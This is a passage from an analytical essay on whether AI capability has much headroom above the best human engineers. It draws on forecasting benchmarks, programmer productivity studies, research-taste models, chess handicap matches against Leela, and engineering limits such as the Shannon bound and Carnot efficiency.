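AI has improved quickly at forecasting since that prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. An earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found that the best AI models were about a year of progress behind the superforecasters and projected that they would catch up in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off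 events.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. Superforecasters quoted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that on many questions access to data helps more than judgement, and that with enough AI entries one will eventually match the humans by luck.

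The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
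| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of them ranked above every individual bot. That September, an AI won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that the two were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

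Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still holds as worded, since AI has roughly caught up with trained teams but has not clearly passed them. This only weakly supports their explanation. AI that would eventually far surpass human forecasters would also have to match them at some point, and two close seasons are too few to show whether AI is levelling off near the human level or moving past it.

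*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) provides a little more evidence for a nearby limit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so they could copy it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If the price's remaining error were mostly chance, we would expect no forecaster to clearly beat it. But a market price pools the judgement of many traders, so a forecaster could be much better than any one of them and still improve on the price only slightly.

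Forecasting is also a favourable case for a low ceiling because chance plays such a large part in it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor chose it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks AI already equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he asks how well this success will carry over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are closer to an engineer's work, which largely consists of predicting the effects of changing a design.

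## What does the spread of ability among people show?

A ceiling just above the best human engineers might show in how much those engineers differ from one another. If they are all about equally good, further improvement may be getting hard at their level, and a ceiling may be near. Large differences between them would suggest that small gains in ability may still produce large gains in output at the top of the human range, and it would be odd for that to stop exactly at the best person alive. However, researchers can measure only output, which also varies with luck, the difficulty of the tasks, and how credit is divided.

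### Timing programmers

The best-known figure, that one programmer can be 28 times as fast as another, comes from an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968). *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* mainly tested whether programmers debug faster at a terminal than when they hand in each run and wait two hours for the result. Twelve programmers, averaging seven years' experience, each wrote one program to evaluate algebraic equations and another to find the path through a maze. They debugged one at a terminal and the other with the two-hour wait. On the algebra program, the slowest needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest 6.

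Dickey (1981) pointed out in *Programmer Variability* that the slower of those two people wrote in machine language and had to wait for each run, while the faster one used a high-level language at a terminal. The recorded hours included the waiting. Dickey attributed a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) got 14 to 1 by comparing only people who worked under the same conditions, and 9.5 to 1 by also leaving out those who had used machine language. Leaving them out is debatable, because choosing good tools is part of engineering ability.

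Prechelt's more basic objection is that the ratio of slowest to fastest grows with the number of people tested, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. Prechelt therefore collected 61 experiments with 614 people and compared typical members of the slower and faster halves. The slower ones usually took about twice as long. Even a reliable ratio of worst to best would be of little use for estimating headroom, which depends on the top of the range.

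The largest study of this kind is *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), by William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In it, 494 people on a training course, most of them professionals, wrote the same ten small programs in C. On a single program, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but the same people were seldom fastest or slowest each time. A typical programmer's rank moved by 249 places over the ten programs, and Nichols attributed about half of the variation to differences in the same person's performance from day to day.

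In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen reanalysed the same data on a logarithmic scale, adjusted for each task's difficulty, and put that share at 37%. By either figure, a single brilliant performance exaggerates a person's ability. If skill and luck are both normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, someone who finishes one task ten times as fast as the average will probably be only three or four times as fast as the average on the next.

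The same data can seem to show a ceiling on programming ability or a long tail of very productive developers, depending on whether one measures time or speed. Nichols, who measured time, said in an interview for Changelog's *The 10x developer myth* that the fast programmers differed less from one another because "you can only go so fast", whereas nothing limits how slow a person can be. Jørgensen measured speed and found the long tail. If three programmers take 1, 4 and 16 hours to do the same task, the slowest is the outlier in hours, but converting to tasks per hour makes the fastest the outlier.

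Ratios avoid this problem. On a scale where the average is 100, the programmers' total times for all ten tasks ran from 23 to 393, so the fastest person was about four times as fast as average and the slowest about four times as slow. The fast end was no more compressed than the slow end, which is some evidence against a ceiling within the human range of speed. However, the tasks were afternoon exercises, and the instructors supplied the algorithms. Nichols claims that the best programmers are not much more productive than the merely good ones, but limits this claim to routine work.

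On harder problems, developers can differ mainly in whether they succeed rather than in how fast they finish. In another of Jørgensen's data sets, a hundred professional developers attempted five short tasks, and only 15 produced an acceptable solution to the hardest. Among those 15, a developer at the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as fast as one at the 10th, the narrowest spread in any of the 21 tasks Jørgensen examined. That ratio leaves out the other 85 developers, so it doesn't show that the group had reached a limit.

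### A few people with most of the output

Outside programming, the best performers often seem to be much further ahead of the rest. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compared two ways of describing performance in 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. One was a normal distribution, in which nearly everyone is close to the average. The other was a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few people produce a large share of the total. For the 490,185 researchers who published in the leading journals of 54 fields between 2000 and 2009, the power law fitted better in every field.

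This agrees with Lotka's law, a rule about scientific publishing that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1926. Under this law, the number of authors who publish n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be about 25 with two, 11 with three, and one with ten. About 61% of authors would publish only once, and about 6% would publish ten or more papers.

These numbers are not a reliable measure of differences in ability. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for a paper, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for many papers that other people had mostly written. They also included only researchers with at least one paper in a leading journal, which removed most of the lower end of the distribution and made the rest look more lopsided. They compared only two shapes, a normal curve and a power law, and even a very bad fit for the normal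 curve would not show that the power law was right. Jørgensen tried six shapes on programmers' speed and found that the best fits usually had longer tails than a normal distribution but shorter tails than a pure power law.

Success can also lead to more success, because a researcher with several good papers gets more money, students and collaborators, and so publishes more. Jørgensen looked for a similar effect in programmers and found that the gaps between them did not widen with experience, so accumulated advantage probably explains little of the spread on set tasks. It is harder to rule out in real jobs. Jørgensen cites a study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years, in which the top quarter completed 77% of the tasks and one person completed 8.3%. But not all of them worked on it full time, so part of the gap may reflect how much time each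 person spent on it.

Heavy tails are therefore only weak evidence that there is much room for ability above the human level. They show that output can keep rising steeply at the top of the human range. But if much of that rise comes from money, staff and credit, a better mind would not necessarily continue it.

### Skills that multiply

Large gaps in output can also arise from small gaps in skill, as in the compounding model from Second Thoughts. If a programmer's overall productivity, P, is the product of k separate factors, then

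log P = log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₖ

A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so the logarithm of productivity will be roughly normal and productivity itself will have a long upper tail. This shape, called lognormal, is one of the two that fitted Jørgensen's programmers best.

The size of the gaps depends on whether the same people are good at everything. Suppose one standard deviation of any single skill makes a programmer 20% faster. The table shows how fast someone three standard deviations above average overall would be compared with an average programmer.

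| Number of skills | If the skills are unrelated | If they rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2.6 times | 5.2 times |
| 10 | 5.6 times | 237 times |

When skills are unrelated, hardly anyone is outstanding at all ten, but an AI could be. An AI three standard deviations above average in each skill would be 237 times as productive as an average programmer and about 42 times as productive as the person in the middle column of the bottom row, without surpassing the best people in any one skill. Real skills are partly related, so the true advantage would be smaller.

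This matters for the low-ceiling claim, which compares one AI with ten of the best engineers. Ten specialists, each outstanding at one skill, could in principle have all the same skills between them. They would have to explain their decisions to one another, and a planner who doesn't understand the later steps may choose a plan that makes them harder. Still, a team could match a good deal of the advantage that comes from combining human skills in one mind.

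Second Thoughts uses an old puzzle to show how much the choice of plan matters. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. Adding up the fly's ever shorter trips as an infinite series gives the total distance it travels, but it is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A fast enough thinker can make up for a poor plan, at least on a small problem. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer immediately and then said he had summed the series.

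If compounding is as important as the model implies, the gaps between people should be wider on bigger projects. The evidence for this is mixed. Prechelt looked for this trend in the 61 experiments and found none, and longer tasks may even have had smaller gaps. However, those tasks mostly lasted hours rather than weeks. Jørgensen found wider gaps on more complex tasks. On a web project that took 41 hours on average, for example, the spread was large even though all 16 developers had done well for previous clients.

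### The case of Einstein

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues from Albert Einstein's career that, near his level, small changes in intelligence make a large difference to what a mind can accomplish. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. He completed general relativity a decade later. Yet his brain had the same basic design as any other physicist's, and he had not needed three times as much training. The essay concludes that an AI that reached Einstein's level might quickly go much further.

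If ability were normally distributed, the most able of eight billion people would typically be only about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the second. So if Einstein achieved far more than the next physicist, either output rises extremely steeply with ability at the top, ability is heavy-tailed, or something besides ability produced his lead.

One critic, commenting on the essay, chose the last explanation. A physicist who is somewhat more insightful than everyone else will get to the undiscovered physics first, so being first is almost no evidence of how much more able that physicist is in absolute terms. If two physicists start each new problem at the same time, and one needs ten months to solve it while the other needs eleven, the faster one makes every discovery even though their speeds differ by only 10%.

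This explains some of Einstein's record better than the rest. Second Thoughts reports that physicists generally think someone else would eventually have found special relativity, but that general relativity might have taken much longer without Einstein. It also cites Charles Darwin as an example of exceptional talent, since anyone could have observed the effects of natural selection. But Alfred Russel Wallace independently worked out the same theory before Darwin published it, so Darwin's lead was not very large.

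Another commenter asked why, if a slight advantage is enough, there are not many more Einsteins now that there are far more researchers. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, so the same ability would now achieve less. Someone else replied that breakthroughs also depend on a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas and drop those that fail, which may be rare even among very intelligent people.

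Einstein's lead over his contemporaries also has a possible biological explanation that would not carry over to AI. Humans evolved under little selection for skill at abstract physics, so a small change in how a brain develops might greatly improve it. Developers already train AI systems on abstract problems, so they may have made most of the equivalent changes before an AI reaches Einstein's level. Einstein is good evidence that the ceiling is well above the level of an ordinary physics professor, but his lead is little help in estimating how far above him it is.

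### A curve for research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, an attempt to quantify the value of better researchers. The model relies heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and learning from the results. Taste is close to engineering ability as defined at the start, because it determines how much progress a researcher gets from a given number of experiments.

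The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. In the simple form of the model, taste grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations, z, above the median:

taste = 3.7^(z / 3)

So each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55. Jørgensen's analysis of the 494 programmers implies a similar figure for coding speed, about 1.6 after removing day-to-day variation. The assumption therefore looks reasonable within the human range, although coding speed and taste are different abilities.

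Above that range, the model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the company's top human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median. If the top human is three standard deviations above the median, the AI is nine above it. The formula then gives 3.7 cubed, so the AI would get about 50 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher and about 14 times as much as the top human. A team of ten top researchers could not match it with the same experiments unless working together improved their taste.

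The same formula does not explain Einstein's achievements, because a lead of 0.15 standard deviations would improve taste by only about 7%. If he achieved far more than the next best physicist, and ability is normally distributed, then either the curve is much steeper at the top than the model assumes or most of his lead came from something other than taste.

The model's creators have one piece of evidence about the shape of the curve near the top, a survey with 12 respondents. They used the answers to compare how much taste improves per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with how much it improves per standard deviation between the median and the top. A ratio below one would suggest that taste improves more slowly near the top, and a ratio above one that it improves faster. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and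 0.95 assuming the best of 100. Neither figure shows much sign of a ceiling, but both rest on the respondents' opinions, and one of the model's creators warned against putting much weight on them.

A researcher who had discussed the model with its creators doubted that anyone could know whether a mind nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. They replied that the full model does not quite predict this, because it includes a limit on taste. An exponential curve is a good approximation around the human range, but further up the model's curve flattens towards the limit. The figure of 50 comes from extending the exponential without that flattening. The real figure would be lower by an amount that depends on where the limit lies, which a survey about human researchers cannot show.

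Taste may also be less fixed than the formula suggests. One commenter described it as rules of thumb that people acquire by running experiments or learning about other people's. These rules become less reliable as a field moves on to new questions. If so, a better mind would need fewer experiments to acquire taste, but it would still need some, and it would have to keep running new ones.

### Better designs or fewer faults?

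A curve fitted to human researchers can be extended to better machines only if those machines would differ from the best humans in the same way that the best humans differ from the rest. Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at AI Impacts, gives a reason to doubt this in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She says the cleverest people may simply have better-working copies of the same design as everyone else. She was answering the argument that AI will pass from the level of the dullest person to that of the cleverest almost at once, because their brains are nearly identical.

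Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike. Some can go hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. An owner could repair a slow car in an afternoon, but someone building a car from nothing, who had just got it to two miles per hour, might need two centuries to match the fast ones. The broken car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Similarly, Grace notes that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, and that AI wasn't about to overtake the living when it passed the level of dead people years ago.

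In people, the faults may be harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. This balance would keep some people cleverer than others even if the brain's design were very hard to improve. So if mutations cause much of the variation, we can learn little from the gap between an average engineer and a great one about how hard it is to build something better than the great one. Grace considers this explanation of the variation too likely to ignore, but does not claim to know that it is right.

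This weakens the Einstein argument, since Einstein may have had a brain with unusually few faults rather than a slightly improved design. It equally weakens the evidence for a ceiling, because the best engineers might bunch together near the limit of the human design, a limit that might not apply to a machine.

Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, thinks mutations do not fully explain why AI took decades to cross the human range in games such as chess, when the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein. He suggests that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even a person with many harmful mutations is well ahead of a chimpanzee. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference about as large as that between the smallest of those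 brains and a chimpanzee's. If evolution produced such a large advance in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design is in place. Alexander offers this as a guess, and brain size is only a rough guide to ability.

The mutation argument can even support large headroom, because everyone alive carries harmful mutations. Alexander cites a calculation by Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people "a hundred standard deviations above average" in intelligence. For comparison, in 10,000 coin tosses the average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so 10,000 heads would be a hundred standard deviations above average. If 10,000 genetic variants each raised or lowered intelligence slightly, a person with every favourable variant would be just as far above average. But biologists can observe the effects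 of these variants only in ordinary people. Removing harmful mutations can raise intelligence only as far as the human design allows, so the effects might stop adding up long before a hundred standard deviations.

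## How far above the best players have machines got in games?

Games give the most direct measurements of how much room there is above the human level, because people and machines can play each other under the same rules. In chess, Go and draughts, programs took decades to get from beginner level to that of the best human. The dates below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The early dates are uncertain.

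| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play by 2007 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore treats 2006 as the year machines passed the best human players. That year, a program called Rybka reached an Elo rating of 2902, above the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set later.

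Progress in computer chess did not slow as programs approached the level of the best humans, as it should have if those players had been close to a ceiling. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558. That is 676 points above the human record, which implies odds of about 49 to 1 in the program's favor. Faster computers account for some of the gain. The comparison with people is rough because the later ratings come largely from games between programs.

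Humans may simply be bad at chess. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the video game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Brains that evolved for other purposes might play chess in a similarly roundabout way, which would leave a lot of room for machines to do better. Alexander doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people's driving ability also varies widely, even though driving seems to suit our brains much better. But if this explanation is right about chess, it may well be right about engineering, which evolution did not prepare us for either.

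### Giving away a piece

Second Thoughts described the machines' lead in chess as modest, more like a rifle against a musket than a space laser against a club. It argued that a computer starting without its queen could not beat the human champion. Handicaps are a good way to measure a large lead because a program's owner can keep removing its pieces until the games are close.

The claim about the queen was reasonable at the time. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the top programs could not consistently beat strong amateurs after giving up a piece. Since then, volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned by playing itself.

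A normal chess program looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. This works badly when the program starts without its queen, because every move loses against those replies, so its search gives little preference to moves that set the opponent a difficult problem. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but wins only a third of the time against someone who always plays rock.

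Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions of Leela on his home computers, described the changes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. At first the team only adjusted a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained new neural networks on between 100,000 and 500,000 handicap games, typically played against networks that imitate human players. In February 2025 they added Joshi's method, search-contempt, in which the search stops improving the opponent's possible replies after a fixed number of tries but keeps improving Leela's own moves.

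Joshi tested this with Leela playing a fixed opponent without its queen.

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more search time eventually made Leela play worse, because it rejected its best traps after finding replies that the opponent would have missed. So beating people from a bad position is partly a separate skill from finding the best move.

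The adapted versions soon did far better than Second Thoughts had expected. These are some of the results, with Leela's wins first.

| Opponent | Missing piece | Time for each player | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Slow "classical" limit | 1, 5, 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13, 2, 1 |
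| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) contrasts grandmaster Lenderman's unofficial match with the record of an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, which had won only 3 games and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

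Nakamura is one of the best fast players in the world. His 14–2 defeat was a good result, because other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook, but he lost 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

Nakamura also drew a match against Leela without its queen at bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the match lasted only five games and Nakamura played White in three of them, although the team had trained that network only to play White (Kaufman, 2025, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). But a larger set of games points the same way. By late January 2025, Leela had won 338, drawn 50 and lost 58 one-minute games without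 its queen against players with very high online ratings.

Some of this success comes from the opponents' weaknesses, so it helps to compare it with a person's results under a similar handicap. Nakamura once reached an online blitz rating of about 2300 while giving up his queen for a knight, a bishop or slightly more in every game. Kaufman (2024), in *LeelaPieceOdds*, estimated that Leela would be rated about 3200 with a slightly larger handicap. The estimate is rough because he had to convert ratings between websites and time limits, but a lead of around 900 points over one of the best humans at the same task is very large.

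### More time to think

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that fast games prove little because people make silly mistakes in them. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he asked for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games.

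The slow games support Whittington to some extent. Benjamin, a former US champion, won his match by 4.5 to 3.5. According to Kaufman's account in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Leela took only about a second per move at first, and Benjamin won the first two games. After the third, the team gave Leela 50% more time per move, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew the others. Five games are too few to show that the extra time improved its results.

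The Jerusalem event, on 29 November 2025, is better evidence about rook odds. Its players competed for prize money, mostly on real boards, and the strongest was an international master, one rank below grandmaster. Leela played at blitz speed, with one home computer running up to 12 games at once, while the humans had more time. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the project's own report, calculates that Leela performed like a player rated 2321. It had performed at 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters, also without a rook. So the extra time was worth almost 600 points to the humans, against the usual estimate of about 500 for games without a handicap.

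Lc0 estimates that in slow games Leela without a rook would be an even match for an international master rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight would be an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The very best players are rated well above 2600, so they should still win slow games with an extra knight, and win easily with an extra queen. Second Thoughts was therefore wrong about the fastest games but is probably still right about slow ones, at least against Leela on a home computer.

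A challenge in March 2026 tested a handicap worth more than a rook but less than a queen. Leela gave up its queen for a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody came close with three minutes per game, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, then won 20–14. Every other grandmaster and international master who tried the longer limit failed. The extra second mattered because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. A similar challenge, with Leela giving up both knights, opened on 21 March.

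The value of extra time also gives a rough idea of how a team might do, which matters because the low-ceiling claim compares one AI with ten people. In a 60-move game, each player has about five minutes at the blitz limit and two hours at the slow one, so 24 times as long to think is worth 500 to 600 points. If ten top players together were as good as one with ten times as long, and extra time stayed as valuable beyond two hours, the team would gain about 360 to 430 points. Both assumptions are generous to the team, and the gain is still well short of the 676 points by which the best program led the human record in 2020.

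So the chess version of the low-ceiling claim is probably false. However, that claim is about the quality of thinking with computing power held fixed, and Leela examined about 20,000 positions a second in the match against Benjamin. We can't tell from the ratings how much of a program's lead comes from better judgement and how much from speed.

### Close to perfect play

Draughts has a hard ceiling. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that either player can force a draw from the starting position, so no opponent, however intelligent, could beat a person who knew how to do that. AI Impacts notes that a program could still get better at beating players who make mistakes, since a strategy that guarantees a draw is not necessarily the one that wins most often.

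Chess may be approaching a similar limit. Joshi reports that most top-level games are draws, and Leela drew most of its games against itself with ordinary search. A discussion among chess programmers is titled *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*, meaning that doubling the number of processor cores now raises a leading program's Elo rating by only a few points. Human players gain more than 100 points from each doubling of thinking time between blitz and slow time limits.

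Draws don't prove that play is perfect, though. One participant in that discussion pointed out that an older version of Stockfish also drew a very high proportion of games against itself, yet newer versions are measurably stronger. Ratings can also understate improvement at this level. A perfect player that drew 90% of its games against today's best program and won the rest would score 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points.

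The best programs may therefore be close to the ceiling, at least judging by results from the normal starting position, while the best humans are hundreds of rating points below it. The same could be true of engineering, so if future AI systems stop improving because their designs are nearly optimal, that wouldn't show that human engineers were nearly as good.

### From chess to engineering

Leela's handicap wins depend on its opponents' mistakes. Another participant in the discussion with Whittington observed that someone who plays well will always win with a queen for a knight, so Leela cannot even draw unless the human blunders. An engineer designing a bridge has no opponent who might blunder, so the skill search-contempt adds is of little use in most engineering. It might matter in computer security, where attackers look for other people's mistakes.

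The human errors are more relevant to engineering. A perfect player with an extra rook would win every time, but the players in Jerusalem won only 5 of their 31 games, even with 90 minutes to think. Those who won had Stockfish accuracy scores of at least 97%, while some players lost with scores above 90%. People can likewise fail to solve an engineering problem when they have everything they need, and a machine that made fewer errors would do better even with no opponent making mistakes.

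These games also count against the suggestion by Second Thoughts that a machine's advantage shrinks as problems become more complex. In Jerusalem, humans won by simplifying the position and usually lost by missing something in a complicated one. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explained that when Leela has only a few pieces left, a person can check each of its possible moves. More pieces on the board give a better player more to find. Engineering problems have far more possibilities than a chess position, which might increase a better mind's advantage, provided it can learn which possibilities matter.

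That kind of learning is unusually easy in chess and Go, because a program can practise quickly under fixed rules. AlphaZero played 44 million practice games, and even Leela's handicap training took hundreds of thousands. So chess is a better guide to work that a computer can test quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster, than to work where each attempt requires a new factory or a clinical trial.

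## How does difficulty grow as a technology nears its limits?

Nobody knows how strong a perfect chess player would be, so we can only guess how close the best programs are. But in some engineering fields, mathematicians or physicists have proved what the best possible result is, so we can measure how much room for improvement is left and see how hard the latest improvements were to make.

### Codes that almost reach the limit

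Noise corrupts some of the bits in a radio message, so engineers add extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved how fast anyone can send data reliably over a noisy channel, whatever code they use. For the standard model of noise, the limit on the rate R, in bits per second, is

R < W × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here W is the bandwidth, or range of frequencies, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Any given rate and bandwidth therefore require a minimum signal power. Engineers measure how far a system is above this minimum in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is about a factor of two.

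*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes how the gap closed. The best results came from *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001). The signal in the first row of the table carries more data per unit of bandwidth than those in the other rows.

| Method | Gap to the Shannon limit | Power above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | about 500% |
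| Turbo codes, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 17% |
| Chung and colleagues, simulated code | 0.040 dB | 0.9% |
| Chung and colleagues, in theory, for very long codes | 0.0045 dB | 0.1% |

Getting this close requires very long codes. According to *Error correcting codes and spatial coupling* (2014), the block length in bits of any code must grow at least as fast as the inverse square of the remaining gap in data rate, at a fixed error rate. Halving the gap therefore requires a block at least four times as long, or about sixteen times as long with polar codes, a family that provably approaches the limit. The simulated code in the table used blocks of ten million bits, and a receiver has to wait for a whole block before it can finish decoding.

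Longer blocks also take more energy to decode. Blake and Kschischang (2014), in *Energy Consumption of VLSI Decoders*, proved that in a standard model of computer circuits, the decoding energy per bit grows without bound as codes approach the limit. At some point, getting closer uses more energy in the receiver than it saves in the transmitter. But if their formula holds at practical lengths, the minimum they proved is only about 18% higher for a block of ten million bits than for one of 100,000. For a simple decoder they describe, the energy per bit could rise more than a hundredfold. So a better engineer might still greatly improve the decoder, even though the code itself can barely be improved.

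Ability probably also affected how soon engineers got this far. For the first couple of decades, most coding theorists worked on algebraic codes, which turned out to be the wrong approach. Robert Gallager had invented the right kind of code by the early 1960s, and Chung and colleagues needed only one major addition, letting some bits take part in many more checks than others. Gallager's codes were too complex for the computers of the time, but Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why researchers kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s. More able researchers might have reached the limit a decade or two earlier, though they could not have gone past it.

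### Gas-fired power plants

A gas-fired plant turns heat into electricity, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of the heat it can use. If an engine takes in heat at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one, its efficiency cannot exceed the Carnot limit:

1 − (lower temperature / higher temperature)

The efficiency limit depends on the temperatures of the gas and the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With gas at 1,600°C and surroundings at 15°C, the limit is about 85%. Real plants take in heat over a range of temperatures, so their limit is lower. Gülen, in *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects for Gas Turbine Development*, estimates that by 2016 the best plants had reached about 82% of this lower limit.

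The records since 2011 come from Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*, announcements by the manufacturer GE, and Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*.

| Year | Plant | Fuel energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Irsching, Germany | 60.75% |
| 2016 | Düsseldorf, Germany | about 61.5% |
| 2016 | Bouchain, France | 62.22% |
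| 2018 | Nishi-Nagoya, Japan | 63.08% |
| 2024 | Keadby, England | 64.18% |

When the Bouchain plant opened, GE said that raising efficiency by 1% normally takes ten years of development. GE made this claim in an announcement celebrating its own plant, but the records rose by about 3.4 percentage points in 13 years. The table shows no obvious slowdown, although five records are too few to be sure.

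Gülen, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, was also too pessimistic. *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?* (2015) put the probable upper limit for the next 15 to 20 years at 63%. Record efficiency passed that level three years later. The forecast was for everyday commercial plants, whereas records are set in favourable conditions, so the error is smaller than it looks. Gülen had also warned readers about such forecasts. In 1941 a committee of eminent experts called the gas turbine hardly feasible for aeroplanes, but German pilots were flying jet fighters three years later.

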